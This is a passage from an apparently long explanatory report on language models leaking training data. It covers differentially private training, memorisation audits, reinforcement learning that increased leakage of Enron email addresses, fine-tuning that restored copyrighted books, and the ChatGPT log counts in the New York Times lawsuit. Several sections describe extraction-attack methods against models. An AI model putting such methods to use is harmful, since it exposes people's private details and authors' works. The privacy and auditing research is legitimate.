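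A developer can choose a larger unit to protect. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) describes a training method that protects everything one user has typed, because people may type the same sensitive phrase several times. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is the better choice where the data clearly belong to particular users. A company training on its customers' messages could use this method, but a general web collection has no reliable record of who wrote what.

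Even protecting whole users would not fully solve the problem. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that differential privacy suits information with clear borders, whereas people routinely write about each other. If Quill's neighbours, employer and courier all mention her address, removing everything Quill wrote would leave the address in the data.

For copyright, the unit of protection matters less for an obscure book than for a popular one. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 sequences, but if the training data contain only one copy, each passage occurs once and has the full protection. Passages from a bestseller that hundreds of websites have copied have almost no protection.

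### The memorisation test

Google also tested directly for copying. The researchers took about a million samples from across the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They counted exact copies and approximate ones, which could differ from the original by up to 10%. They found neither in VaultGemma but detected copying in every ordinary Gemma model.

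VaultGemma used the same training data and filters as Gemma 2, so data filtering doesn't explain the difference. It also used Gemma 2's older training recipe, although newer Gemma models memorise less. The test found no copies in a million samples, so the true rate for passages chosen this way is very likely below three in a million. The test provides little evidence about short personal details or about the most heavily repeated texts, which a broad sample may rarely contain. For details that occur in a single sequence, the proof is better evidence than the test.

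### The loss in ability

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are the models' scores, in per cent, on five of the seven tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
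| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper describes private training as about five years behind ordinary training. Its comparison with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much privacy lowers performance, because Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer recipe. Performance drops most on general knowledge, as expected, because private training makes it hard for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few sources.

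In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined what the model writes when it has not learned the facts. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text, then used another model to split the text into claims and check each one against the real article. On science topics, the article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but trained on the same data, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though all the articles were written after its training data ended.

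The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether a source supported a claim, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The result still matters for privacy, because a model that has not learned someone's address may give someone else's.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained the original small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. VaultGemma did learn common facts at a stricter ε, most likely because its dataset and batches were far larger.

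### Is the cost too high for large models?

One objection to DP-SGD is that it takes more computation than ordinary training, because it has to measure each example's gradient separately instead of only the combined gradient of a batch. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that a straightforward implementation can take prohibitive amounts of memory and computing power, especially with billions of parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* adds that DP-SGD defends against attackers who have the parameters, while users of a hosted chatbot see only its outputs. On this view, a company that never releases its model spends extra computing power on protection it doesn't need. This argument has some force for hosted chatbots, but it doesn't apply to open models such as VaultGemma.

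Engineers have made good progress in reducing the extra computation that private training needs. *FlashDP* (2025) reports privately training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model at 90% of the normal speed, in a software test that did not produce a finished model. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) estimates the length of each gradient instead of calculating it exactly, and its privacy proof accounts for the estimation error. The method used less memory and computing power than exact clipping to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model, with no loss of performance.

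Faster software does not remove the noise. McKenna and colleagues measured its effect by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. With data from 100 million people and ε at 1, computing power beyond about 10²⁰ operations hardly improved the loss unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

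The same results explain how VaultGemma was possible. McKenna and colleagues found that choosing the right model size, batch size and number of steps could reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 5 to 100, compared with less suitable settings. The best private models are small and train on far more text than usual. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. Over 100,000 steps, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, so it saw its 13 trillion tokens of data about four times. Its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

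The outlook for larger models is discouraging, because McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best way to train even a billion-parameter model might require text from a billion people, with a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10). *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that privacy need not slow the rate of learning in two idealised language tasks, but developers can't use that result to work out how much data a useful chatbot would need. At the end of 2026, VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model pretrained from scratch with differential privacy.

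### Private fine-tuning

Developers can use less compute by pretraining a model in the ordinary way and applying DP-SGD only during fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because it doesn't protect text the model memorised in pretraining.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how well it protects the fine-tuning data. They added 800 email addresses and telephone numbers to the data, each 1 to 50 times, and fine-tuned four models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. Then they gave each model the text that came before a detail and checked whether its output contained the detail.

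Clipping without noise was unreliable. In Llama 3.2 1B, it reduced the share of details recovered at 10 copies from 64% to almost zero, but at 50 copies all of them were still recovered. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping increased the share recovered at 50 copies from 62% to 83%. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded in any model. The mathematical limit is useless for 50 copies at that setting, so the protection in practice was much stronger than the proof guarantees. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still recover something.

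The noise also made the models much worse at their tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% when noise was added, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%. Random guessing scores about 33% on this test.

Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned VaultGemma, among other models, without any privacy protection. It memorised the new details more slowly than the others, but at 50 copies it still revealed 46% of them. Google's guarantee covers only the text used in pretraining, so a company that fine-tunes VaultGemma on customer records in the ordinary way gets no guarantee for those records.

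## Reinforcement learning on harmless facts that increased leakage of email addresses

Fine-tuning a model on customer records may teach it those records. Later training can also make a model reveal text it memorised long before, even if the new data don't include that text. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three chatbots to answer trivia questions that contained no email addresses. Afterwards the models gave out many more real email addresses of Enron employees.

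### The training and the test

The US energy regulator published the emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company, during an investigation, and the Pile includes them. Zhang and Mireshghallah took names and addresses from the message headers and discarded every address that followed one of six common patterns, such as first name, dot, surname, because a model could guess those. They drew 200 of the remaining addresses, asked for each in five wordings, sampled ten replies to each wording and counted only exact matches. In a separate free-recall test, they asked the models to list Enron addresses.

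The 1,052 training questions came from a benchmark presented in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Its creators required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, which most developers probably train on, and kept only questions that five open models all got wrong. The questions therefore concern facts that a model has probably seen but struggles to recall.

The training used GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, which compares several answers to the same question. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it did not, and 0 if it was empty. If 2 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, the average reward is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a fact that the model recalls only occasionally. If all 16 answers are wrong, there is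 no correct answer to reinforce, so this kind of training is better at making existing knowledge easier to recall than at adding new knowledge.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Free recall before | Free recall after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0 | 16 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 5 | 65 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
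| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 50 | 83 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Recall is the share of the 200 addresses that a model produced given ten attempts at a question, so the chance that any single reply contains the address is lower. The number of addresses produced rose from 31 to 74 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and from 1 to 10 for the smallest model.

Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the effect grows with model size because the largest model had the largest absolute increase, but the evidence is weak. The proportional increase was greatest in the smallest model, free recall rose most in the mid-sized one, and the three models differ in design and training data as well as size.

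### Invented addresses, refusals and general knowledge

A model that had become more willing to make up addresses might get some right by luck. To check for this, the researchers invented 100 people and gave them addresses made from a few letters of the name and two digits. The models' recall of these addresses stayed at zero throughout training. In free recall, DeepSeek listed more addresses after training, and the share that were real barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%.

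The increase probably did not come from the models refusing less often to give addresses they could already produce. The share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were not refusals rose only from 13.7% to 18.8%, or about 1.4 times, while its recall rose tenfold. DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change. The refusal detector is crude, because it looks for phrases such as "I cannot", but it would have to miss a very large change in refusals for that change to explain these results.

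The researchers also tested whether the training had changed the models' general abilities, using 60 multiple-choice questions on geography, history and biology from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Qwen3-8B scored between 78% and 89% during training, with no lasting decline. With so few questions, the margin of error is nine or ten percentage points, so the test would detect serious damage but not a small loss.

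Developers commonly test a new version for general ability and for refusals before they release it. DeepSeek would have scored much the same on both before and after the training, even though it gave out more than twice as many of the test addresses afterwards. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Privacy Collapse*. They fine-tuned models on emotional-support or customer-service conversations and tested whether the models shared a user's details only where appropriate. Scores on that test fell by about a fifth, while scores on a safety test moved by at most 2% and scores on a common-sense test held steady or improved. These models failed to keep users' details confidential rather than leaking training data, but the result is further evidence that standard scores are poor indicators of privacy.

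### Weak points in the Enron experiment

Some of the training questions asked for personal data, such as a named person's birthday or home town. These facts are on Wikipedia and mostly harmless, but the training rewarded the model for supplying a detail about a person when given the name, which is also the task in the email test. That similarity may explain part of the increase in leakage. Zhang and Mireshghallah did not repeat the training with other material, such as mathematics problems, so their results can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning in general from that of practice at recalling facts. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, training on school mathematics did almost no harm to privacy.

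The "after" figures come from the checkpoint with the highest recall. The researchers tested the models every 15 steps, and 15 passes through the questions would give about 65 checkpoints to choose from. Choosing the peak exaggerates the rise, which matters most for Qwen3-8B because its rise was nine addresses. A jump from 31 to 74 is too large to come from selection alone. For each model, the researchers report results for one random seed and one learning rate, which they chose after trying several.

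They also left out the term, used by Kassem and many others, that keeps a model near its starting point during reinforcement learning. Including it might have made the effect smaller. The experiment covers only one kind of detail from one collection of English-language emails, which researchers have copied and studied for two decades. It does not show what would happen to telephone numbers, medical records or addresses that appear on only one web page.

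### Memory or a good guess?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, object more broadly to studies of this kind, arguing that much reported leakage of personal data comes from models completing cues in the prompt. Given a name and the start of an email address, a model can often finish the address without having seen it. They measure the cue by finding the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with each part of the address, before and after the @, and dividing the combined length of the two runs by the length of the address. Punctuation and endings such as ".com" don't count.

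The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Given the text that came before each email address in the training data, the largest model completed about 1% of the addresses. The average overlap was 0.90 for those addresses and 0.50 for the rest. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell almost to zero. Many of the telephone numbers that the models "recovered" followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. The best evidence for the objection is that, at the same level of overlap, the model completed addresses that were not in its training data about as often as addresses that were.

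Luo and colleagues also tested an older 6-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails. It completed 333 addresses, just under 1%, and these again overlapped more with the prompt than the rest did. But all their models were small by current standards and had only been pretrained. DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 50 times as many parameters as their largest model and may well have memorised far more.

The Enron design removes the most predictable addresses, which answers part of the objection, but some cues remain. The next table shows them in a hypothetical case where Marta Quill worked at Enron and someone asks for her Enron email address.

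| Part before the @ | Removed by the six patterns? | Overlap of this part | Overlap including "enron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| marta.quill | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| quillm | No | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| qui47 | No | 0.60 | 0.80 |

An address such as "quillm" would stay in the test even though a model could guess it by trying a few common formats. The invented people had addresses like "qui47", which are much harder to guess. The models scored zero on these, so they weren't guessing arbitrary strings correctly, but that doesn't show how many of the 200 real addresses a good guesser would find. A fairer comparison would give the invented people addresses in the same mix of formats as the real ones.

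Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that the objection doesn't apply to free recall because the prompt names nobody. That is mostly right, but a model can supply a common name and write it in Enron's usual address format. The researchers also checked free-recall answers against all the addresses in the corpus, not just the hard ones.

Cues in the prompts can't easily explain the rise on their own, because the prompts were the same before and after training. For cues to explain it, training would have had to make the models better at guessing. This is possible in principle, because the reward gave full marks to any answer that contained the correct fact, and a model might have learned to offer several candidates. However, DeepSeek's steady accuracy in free recall counts against that explanation.

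Comparison with a model that has never seen the addresses would test more directly whether the gain depends on memory. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using two matched versions of a small GPT-2 model, only one of which had trained on 100 Enron addresses. The same later adjustment to both versions raised recovery from 42% to 63% in the version that had seen the addresses. In the other version, recovery stayed at 13%, the share the model could guess from the name alone, so the gain depended on memory.

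The effect almost disappeared when Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character addresses. The model could recite 95% of these just after learning them and 1% after training on other text, and further fine-tuning raised that only to 2%. Later training may mainly revive memories of addresses that the name already hints at. If so, an address can be both partly guessable from the name and leaked from the training data. Whether the model guessed or remembered an address makes no difference to the person who receives the unwanted email, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether a penalty has removed a memory.

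### Fine-tuning that brought back whole books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with copyrighted books. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of an average book in matching runs of at least five words, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on the works of one novelist, the models reproduced large parts of books by more than 30 other authors. They reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, and some unbroken passages exceeded 460 words.

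Coverage adds up matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and short matches make up most of it, so a high score does not mean that a user could read the book from beginning to end. When the models had trained on a different author, about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But for *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of the text in GPT-4o's output, which can't be coincidence.

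Llama 3.1 405B is an open model, so the researchers could compare its training stages. Coverage reached 92% in the base model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning. Instruction tuning had therefore suppressed much of the memorised text without removing it. The system prompt that restored ParaPO's quotations suggested the same about a smaller model.

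The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels restored about as much text as the modern novels did, while machine-written stories restored very little text and almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the pretraining data, which almost certainly included Woolf but not the machine-written stories. Overlap could also explain the effect of trivia answers taken from Wikipedia, but this is only a hypothesis because the Enron experiment used a different training method and had no comparison with unfamiliar material.

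Later training can raise leakage, lower it or leave most of it in place, so a developer can't assume which will happen. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that training two Pythia models on their own output reduced the number of extractable sequences by about 94% and 97%. That test used greedy decoding, so it doesn't show whether the sequences were removed or only suppressed. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), instruction tuning left most leakage of Enron personal details in place in a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right.

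### What training on human feedback memorises

The experiments above concern text that a model memorised before the later training began. That training also uses its own data, often including users' conversations and people's ratings of answers. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this data a model memorises at each stage.

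The researchers worked mainly with a Google model of 1.8 billion parameters that completes computer code. They first fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, then trained a reward model to score completions and used those scores in reinforcement learning. They counted an example as memorised if the model reproduced it with at most 10% of the characters changed and a control model that had not trained on it did not. Some examples contained file paths with invented people's names, which stood in for personal data.

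| How the developer used the data | Whole examples memorised | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model only | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The final model memorised hardly any of the data used to train the reward model, because only a score passes from one to the other. Direct preference learning, in a variant related to the DPO method behind ParaPO, trains the model on the examples themselves. Those results come from different models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is not exact. They also show little memorisation of file paths, which suggests that the risk depends on the type of data. The model memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning after 70 passes. Developers with sensitive ratings data therefore have a good reason to train a reward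 model on it instead of training the final model on it directly.

Text that the model had already memorised in fine-tuning was more persistent. Of 319 such examples, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues' summary calls this a majority, which is slightly too strong for these examples. For file paths, the result depended on the strength of the term that keeps the model near its starting point. The model reproduced 54.8% of the paths before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it reproduced 54.8% with a strong term, 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest.

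A weak term allowed more forgetting in this experiment, whereas Zhang and Mireshghallah used no such term and leakage rose. These results are compatible because the term controls how far training can move the model, while the reward controls the direction. A reward for good code does not specifically favour keeping an old file path, but a reward for recalling obscure facts may make other memories easier to retrieve. A penalty on copied text, such as Kassem's, discourages such recall.

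### Testing after every round of training

A leakage test on an earlier version of a model is weak evidence about the version that people will use. Developers need to repeat the test after each later round of training, including rounds unrelated to privacy, and again on the version they release. Comparing results from just before and after each round shows which training caused a change.

The test needs personal details that the developer knows were in the training data and that are hard to guess from the prompt. It also needs either invented details in the same formats or a comparison model that wasn't trained on the real ones, to measure how often a model could produce the right details by guessing. Long passages need a separate test. In both tests, the developer should vary the wording of the prompts and sample many replies.

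The results should also include refusals and general ability, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense will not leak much. In one of Pappu and colleagues' runs, the model learned to output only the character that begins a comment in Python. Even if none of 200 randomly chosen details appears, the model could reveal up to about 1.5% of the full set under the same test. The test details should be kept out of any leakage penalty, or the model may learn to withhold those details and continue to reveal others.

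None of these experiments tested whether reinforcement learning on facts can undo a penalty on leakage. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who applied NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, to a GPT-2 model before fine-tuning it. Recovery of the addresses was 32% both after unlearning and after fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one small model and one way of trying to recover the addresses. Until there is better evidence, developers who penalise leakage and then continue training should assume that the further training may have undone the penalty's effect.

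Repeating the test can take little compute. Zhang and Mireshghallah used about 210 hours of graphics-processor time for training and only 2 more for all their leakage and knowledge tests. The test is harder to arrange when customers do the later training, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually can't see the original training data and so has no list of real details to test for. The original developer could test customers' versions as part of its fine-tuning service, but once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can test every version they make.

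## Counting copied news articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit has produced a count of leaks in real conversations, which the experiments described so far couldn't provide because researchers chose the prompts. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the court made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and experts for both sides searched them for copied articles. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's own expert found 24 verbatim copies, or about one in 830,000 conversations.

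The *Times* now shares the case with Ziff Davis (which owns CNET), the Center for Investigative Reporting, *The Intercept*, and the publishers of the *Daily News* and seven other papers. Together they claim rights in more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide without a trial on the grounds that there is no real dispute about the important facts.

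OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and cites the low count as evidence that ChatGPT does not replace the articles. The publishers have held back their claims about ChatGPT's output until the court rules on missing evidence. OpenAI filed its reply to the publishers' motion on 23 October (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled by 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

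### What each side's experts found

OpenAI's brief also gives the rates that the publishers' experts calculated.

| Expert for | Conversations with a verbatim copy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% |
| *New York Times* and *Daily News* group | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% |

The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long. The two highest rates are almost the same, so the parties largely agree on what the logs contain, but they dispute whether the logs are a fair sample and whether ordinary conversations are the right place to look.

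The percentages are not all comparable. One copy in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, which is higher than *The Intercept*'s figure, so its expert must have divided by more than 20 million. The counts are also imprecise because of chance. Even in a perfectly random sample, a count of 24 is compatible with a true average between about 15 and 36.

### Tests designed to produce copies

Both sides also tried to make the models copy. OpenAI reports that its expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. In a harder test on 19 articles, 9,400 prompts recovered an average of 2.3% of the text.

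Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that OpenAI never released or with settings that only software developers can use. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each, which is about 35 words of an 800-word article. OpenAI contrasts this with the earlier Google Books case, which Google won, where the opposing side's experts recovered 16% of a book.

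These small percentages can still represent a lot of copying. If the 2.6% refers to all the articles in which these publishers claim rights, it could mean as many as 280,000 articles, compared with two dozen copies in the chat logs. The average could also include some very long copies. If the model reproduced one article in 50 in full and 2% of each of the others, the average would be just under 4%.

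### What the rate depends on

The experts searched only for articles belonging to the five groups of publishers, so text copied from other newspapers or blogs did not count. DeepMind's search, which compared a chatbot's replies with its entire training text, flagged 0.34% of them, about 2,800 times the rate the experts found. That chatbot was older and had not been trained to avoid copying, so the scope of the search explains only part of the gap. Most of the articles on the publishers' list are also old. Two-thirds of the *Times* articles appeared before 1981, and few people ask a chatbot for them.

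The minimum length of a match matters just as much, but OpenAI doesn't say what minimum its expert used to find the 24 copies. In a parallel case, authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin are suing OpenAI over 212 books. OpenAI's memorandum (2026) of the same title in that case reports 14 copied passages in the same 20 million conversations. Twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the others had 67 and 122. A minimum of 50 words would leave two book passages and no news passages. A much lower minimum would find more copies but also produce more false alarms.

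The news count covers only verbatim copies, while the book count includes near-copies. Neither includes summaries, and Stein has held that texts sharing only facts are not similar enough to infringe copyright.

The sample is little use for measuring leaks of personal details because OpenAI masked names and other personal information before handing over the conversations. A search for Marta Quill's address would probably find nothing even if ChatGPT had revealed it.

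The denominator can change the result more than any of these choices. An expert can divide by the 20 million conversations, the roughly 95 million replies they contain, or the number of works.

| Copies divided by | News (24 copies) | Books (14 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (20 million) | 0.00012% | 0.00007% |
| Replies (95 million) | 0.000025% | 0.000015% |
| Works (10.8 million articles, 212 books) | Up to 0.0002% | Up to 6.6% |

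The last row gives maximums because several copies may come from the same work. ChatGPT copied news more often than books per conversation, but a book on the list was up to 30,000 times as likely as an article to appear in the logs, partly because a novel contains far more text to copy and these authors are very popular. The rate per conversation is more useful for estimating how often users receive copied text, but an author assessing the risk to one book needs the rate per work.

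The rate could also be calculated using only the conversations in which copying was at all likely, since most people were presumably asking about recipes, homework or code. In a filing from before the handover, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to be potentially relevant. If copying could have occurred only in those, 24 copies would be a rate of 2% to 12%. The comparison is loose because the publishers made that estimate before they had seen the logs, but it shows how much the millions of unrelated conversations lower the overall rate.

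### From a rate to a number of leaks

A tiny rate can still produce many leaks in a popular product. In OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company puts its users at more than a billion a week. It gives no number of conversations, so the daily volumes here are assumptions:

24 ÷ 20,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,200 copies a day

That is about 438,000 a year. At 100 million conversations a day, it would be 120 a day. At 1 billion, the margin of error in the count of 24 gives a range of roughly 750 to 1,800 a day.

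How serious 1,200 leaks are depends on what they contain. Giving a thousand people 30 words each of an old news report does the newspaper little harm, but most people would call it a serious failure to give that many people somebody's private telephone number, even at a rate of 0.00012%.

The estimate also assumes that today's models copy as often as those in the logs. The publishers originally asked for conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample probably comes from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

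### Deleted logs and undisclosed search tools

In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work on a substantial scale.

News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and of continuing after Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it in May 2025 to keep them. The deletions included chats that users had erased and nearly all the logs from OpenAI's service for software developers. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI also replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample, half of them because it had deleted the originals. The first version of the sample it handed over had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before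 the deadline for collecting evidence.

The other accusation is that OpenAI hid its ability to search conversations. The company told the court that it had no system for finding particular content in large sets of conversations and would have to build one. The publishers say an OpenAI witness later admitted that the company already had such tools. The tools were part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which had also assembled 78 million conversations with personal details removed.

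OpenAI responded in August that the publishers had misrepresented events and were objecting to routine practice in a large lawsuit, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes the company as calling the sanctions request an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI has objected throughout that handing over conversations invades the privacy of people not involved in the dispute. The sanctions request was still pending when the summary-judgment motions were filed in September.

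The replaced conversations alone probably don't explain the low rate. Suppose all 24 copies came from the 18 million conversations that OpenAI did not replace, and that the missing 2 million contained copies ten times as often. The missing conversations would have added about 27 copies, for a total of 51 and a rate still below 0.0003%. The publishers mainly complain that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. Copying from those pages does not leak training data, so including more of these conversations would not necessarily raise the leak rate.

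The deleted conversations are a bigger uncertainty. Someone who used ChatGPT to read an article without paying might be more likely to delete the chat, but there is no public evidence either way. If OpenAI did have working search tools, it could have counted copies each month before deleting anything, which would have made this uncertainty much smaller.

### Are OpenAI's safeguards the reason?

OpenAI credits the low rate to its safeguards. It removes repeated passages from the training data and adjusts pretraining to discourage memorisation. In later training, it teaches models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, though it only outlines this training and doesn't specify the reward or loss. A filter also compares each reply with a list of training passages that the models were most likely to repeat in internal tests. The list covers only a small part of the training text, because checking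 every reply against all of it would take too much computing power.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations that predate the filter. Added to the 20 million, they make 108 million, the size of the larger set that the authors' side searched. The authors' side found 31 book passages in the 108 million, a lower rate than the 14 that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million. If the filter were the main reason for the low rate, the older conversations should contain more copies. This is weak evidence because different people did the counting, but it suggests that copying was already rare without the filter.

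### Long passages from four commercial models

A chatbot that rarely copies in ordinary use may still have memorised whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 11 books still in copyright, along with some older ones, from four commercial models. They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that the model reproduces in long blocks, almost word for word. If these blocks add up to 60,000 words of an 80,000-word novel, recall is 75%. Shorter matches are ignored, so stock phrases can't raise the score as they could in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose coverage measure counted runs of only five words.

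These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Even the lowest figure is about 3,000 words, roughly 70 times as long as the longest news passage in the ChatGPT logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of another book still in copyright. But most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. They used different settings for each model and warn against treating the results as a ranking of the models.

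In the authors' lawsuit, the plaintiffs' expert ran more than 5.3 million prompts on OpenAI's models. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. This percentage covers a single passage, while near-verbatim recall adds up many, so the two are not directly comparable. Both results still suggest that long passages were harder to extract from OpenAI's models than from some competitors' models.

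Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2025 and reported the results to the four companies. In December the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, which the study does not cover, so its figures can't be applied to the chatbots people use now.

### Which measure suits a safety rule?

The number of leaks in ordinary use depends on both how often people ask for memorised text and how readily the model reproduces it. Few people ask ChatGPT for the text of a newspaper from 1975, so the count would be low even if the model had memorised every issue. In a deliberate test, every prompt asks for protected text, so the result depends mainly on the model and its safeguards. The same model could therefore have a leak rate of 0.00012% in conversations and still reproduce most of a novel when someone deliberately tries to extract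 it.

OpenAI reasonably objects to deliberate tests because the publishers' experts built their prompts from the articles themselves, and someone who already has an article gains little by extracting it. No ordinary user would send 250 million prompts either. If the sample is sound, the count from real conversations is better evidence of whether ChatGPT takes readers away from newspapers, a question that matters in a fair-use case.

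A safety rule should be judged mainly by what the model reveals when people deliberately try to extract training data. OpenAI's privacy rule applies to every request, including one from a stalker, and European regulators also take deliberate extraction into account. If nobody in a sample of 20 million conversations asks where Marta Quill lives, the measured leak rate for her address is zero, however easily the model would reveal it. Usage can also change overnight if an extraction method spreads online. Developers can run extraction tests before release, when there are no real conversations to examine.

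Such tests need a stated limit on effort, because enough attempts will extract something from almost any model. A developer could specify that an attacker who knows only a person's name must not obtain the address in 1,000 attempts. For copyright, the limit might give the attacker the free opening paragraph of an article but not the rest. After release, the count from real conversations would serve as a check and might reveal leaks from kinds of requests the testers had not thought to try.
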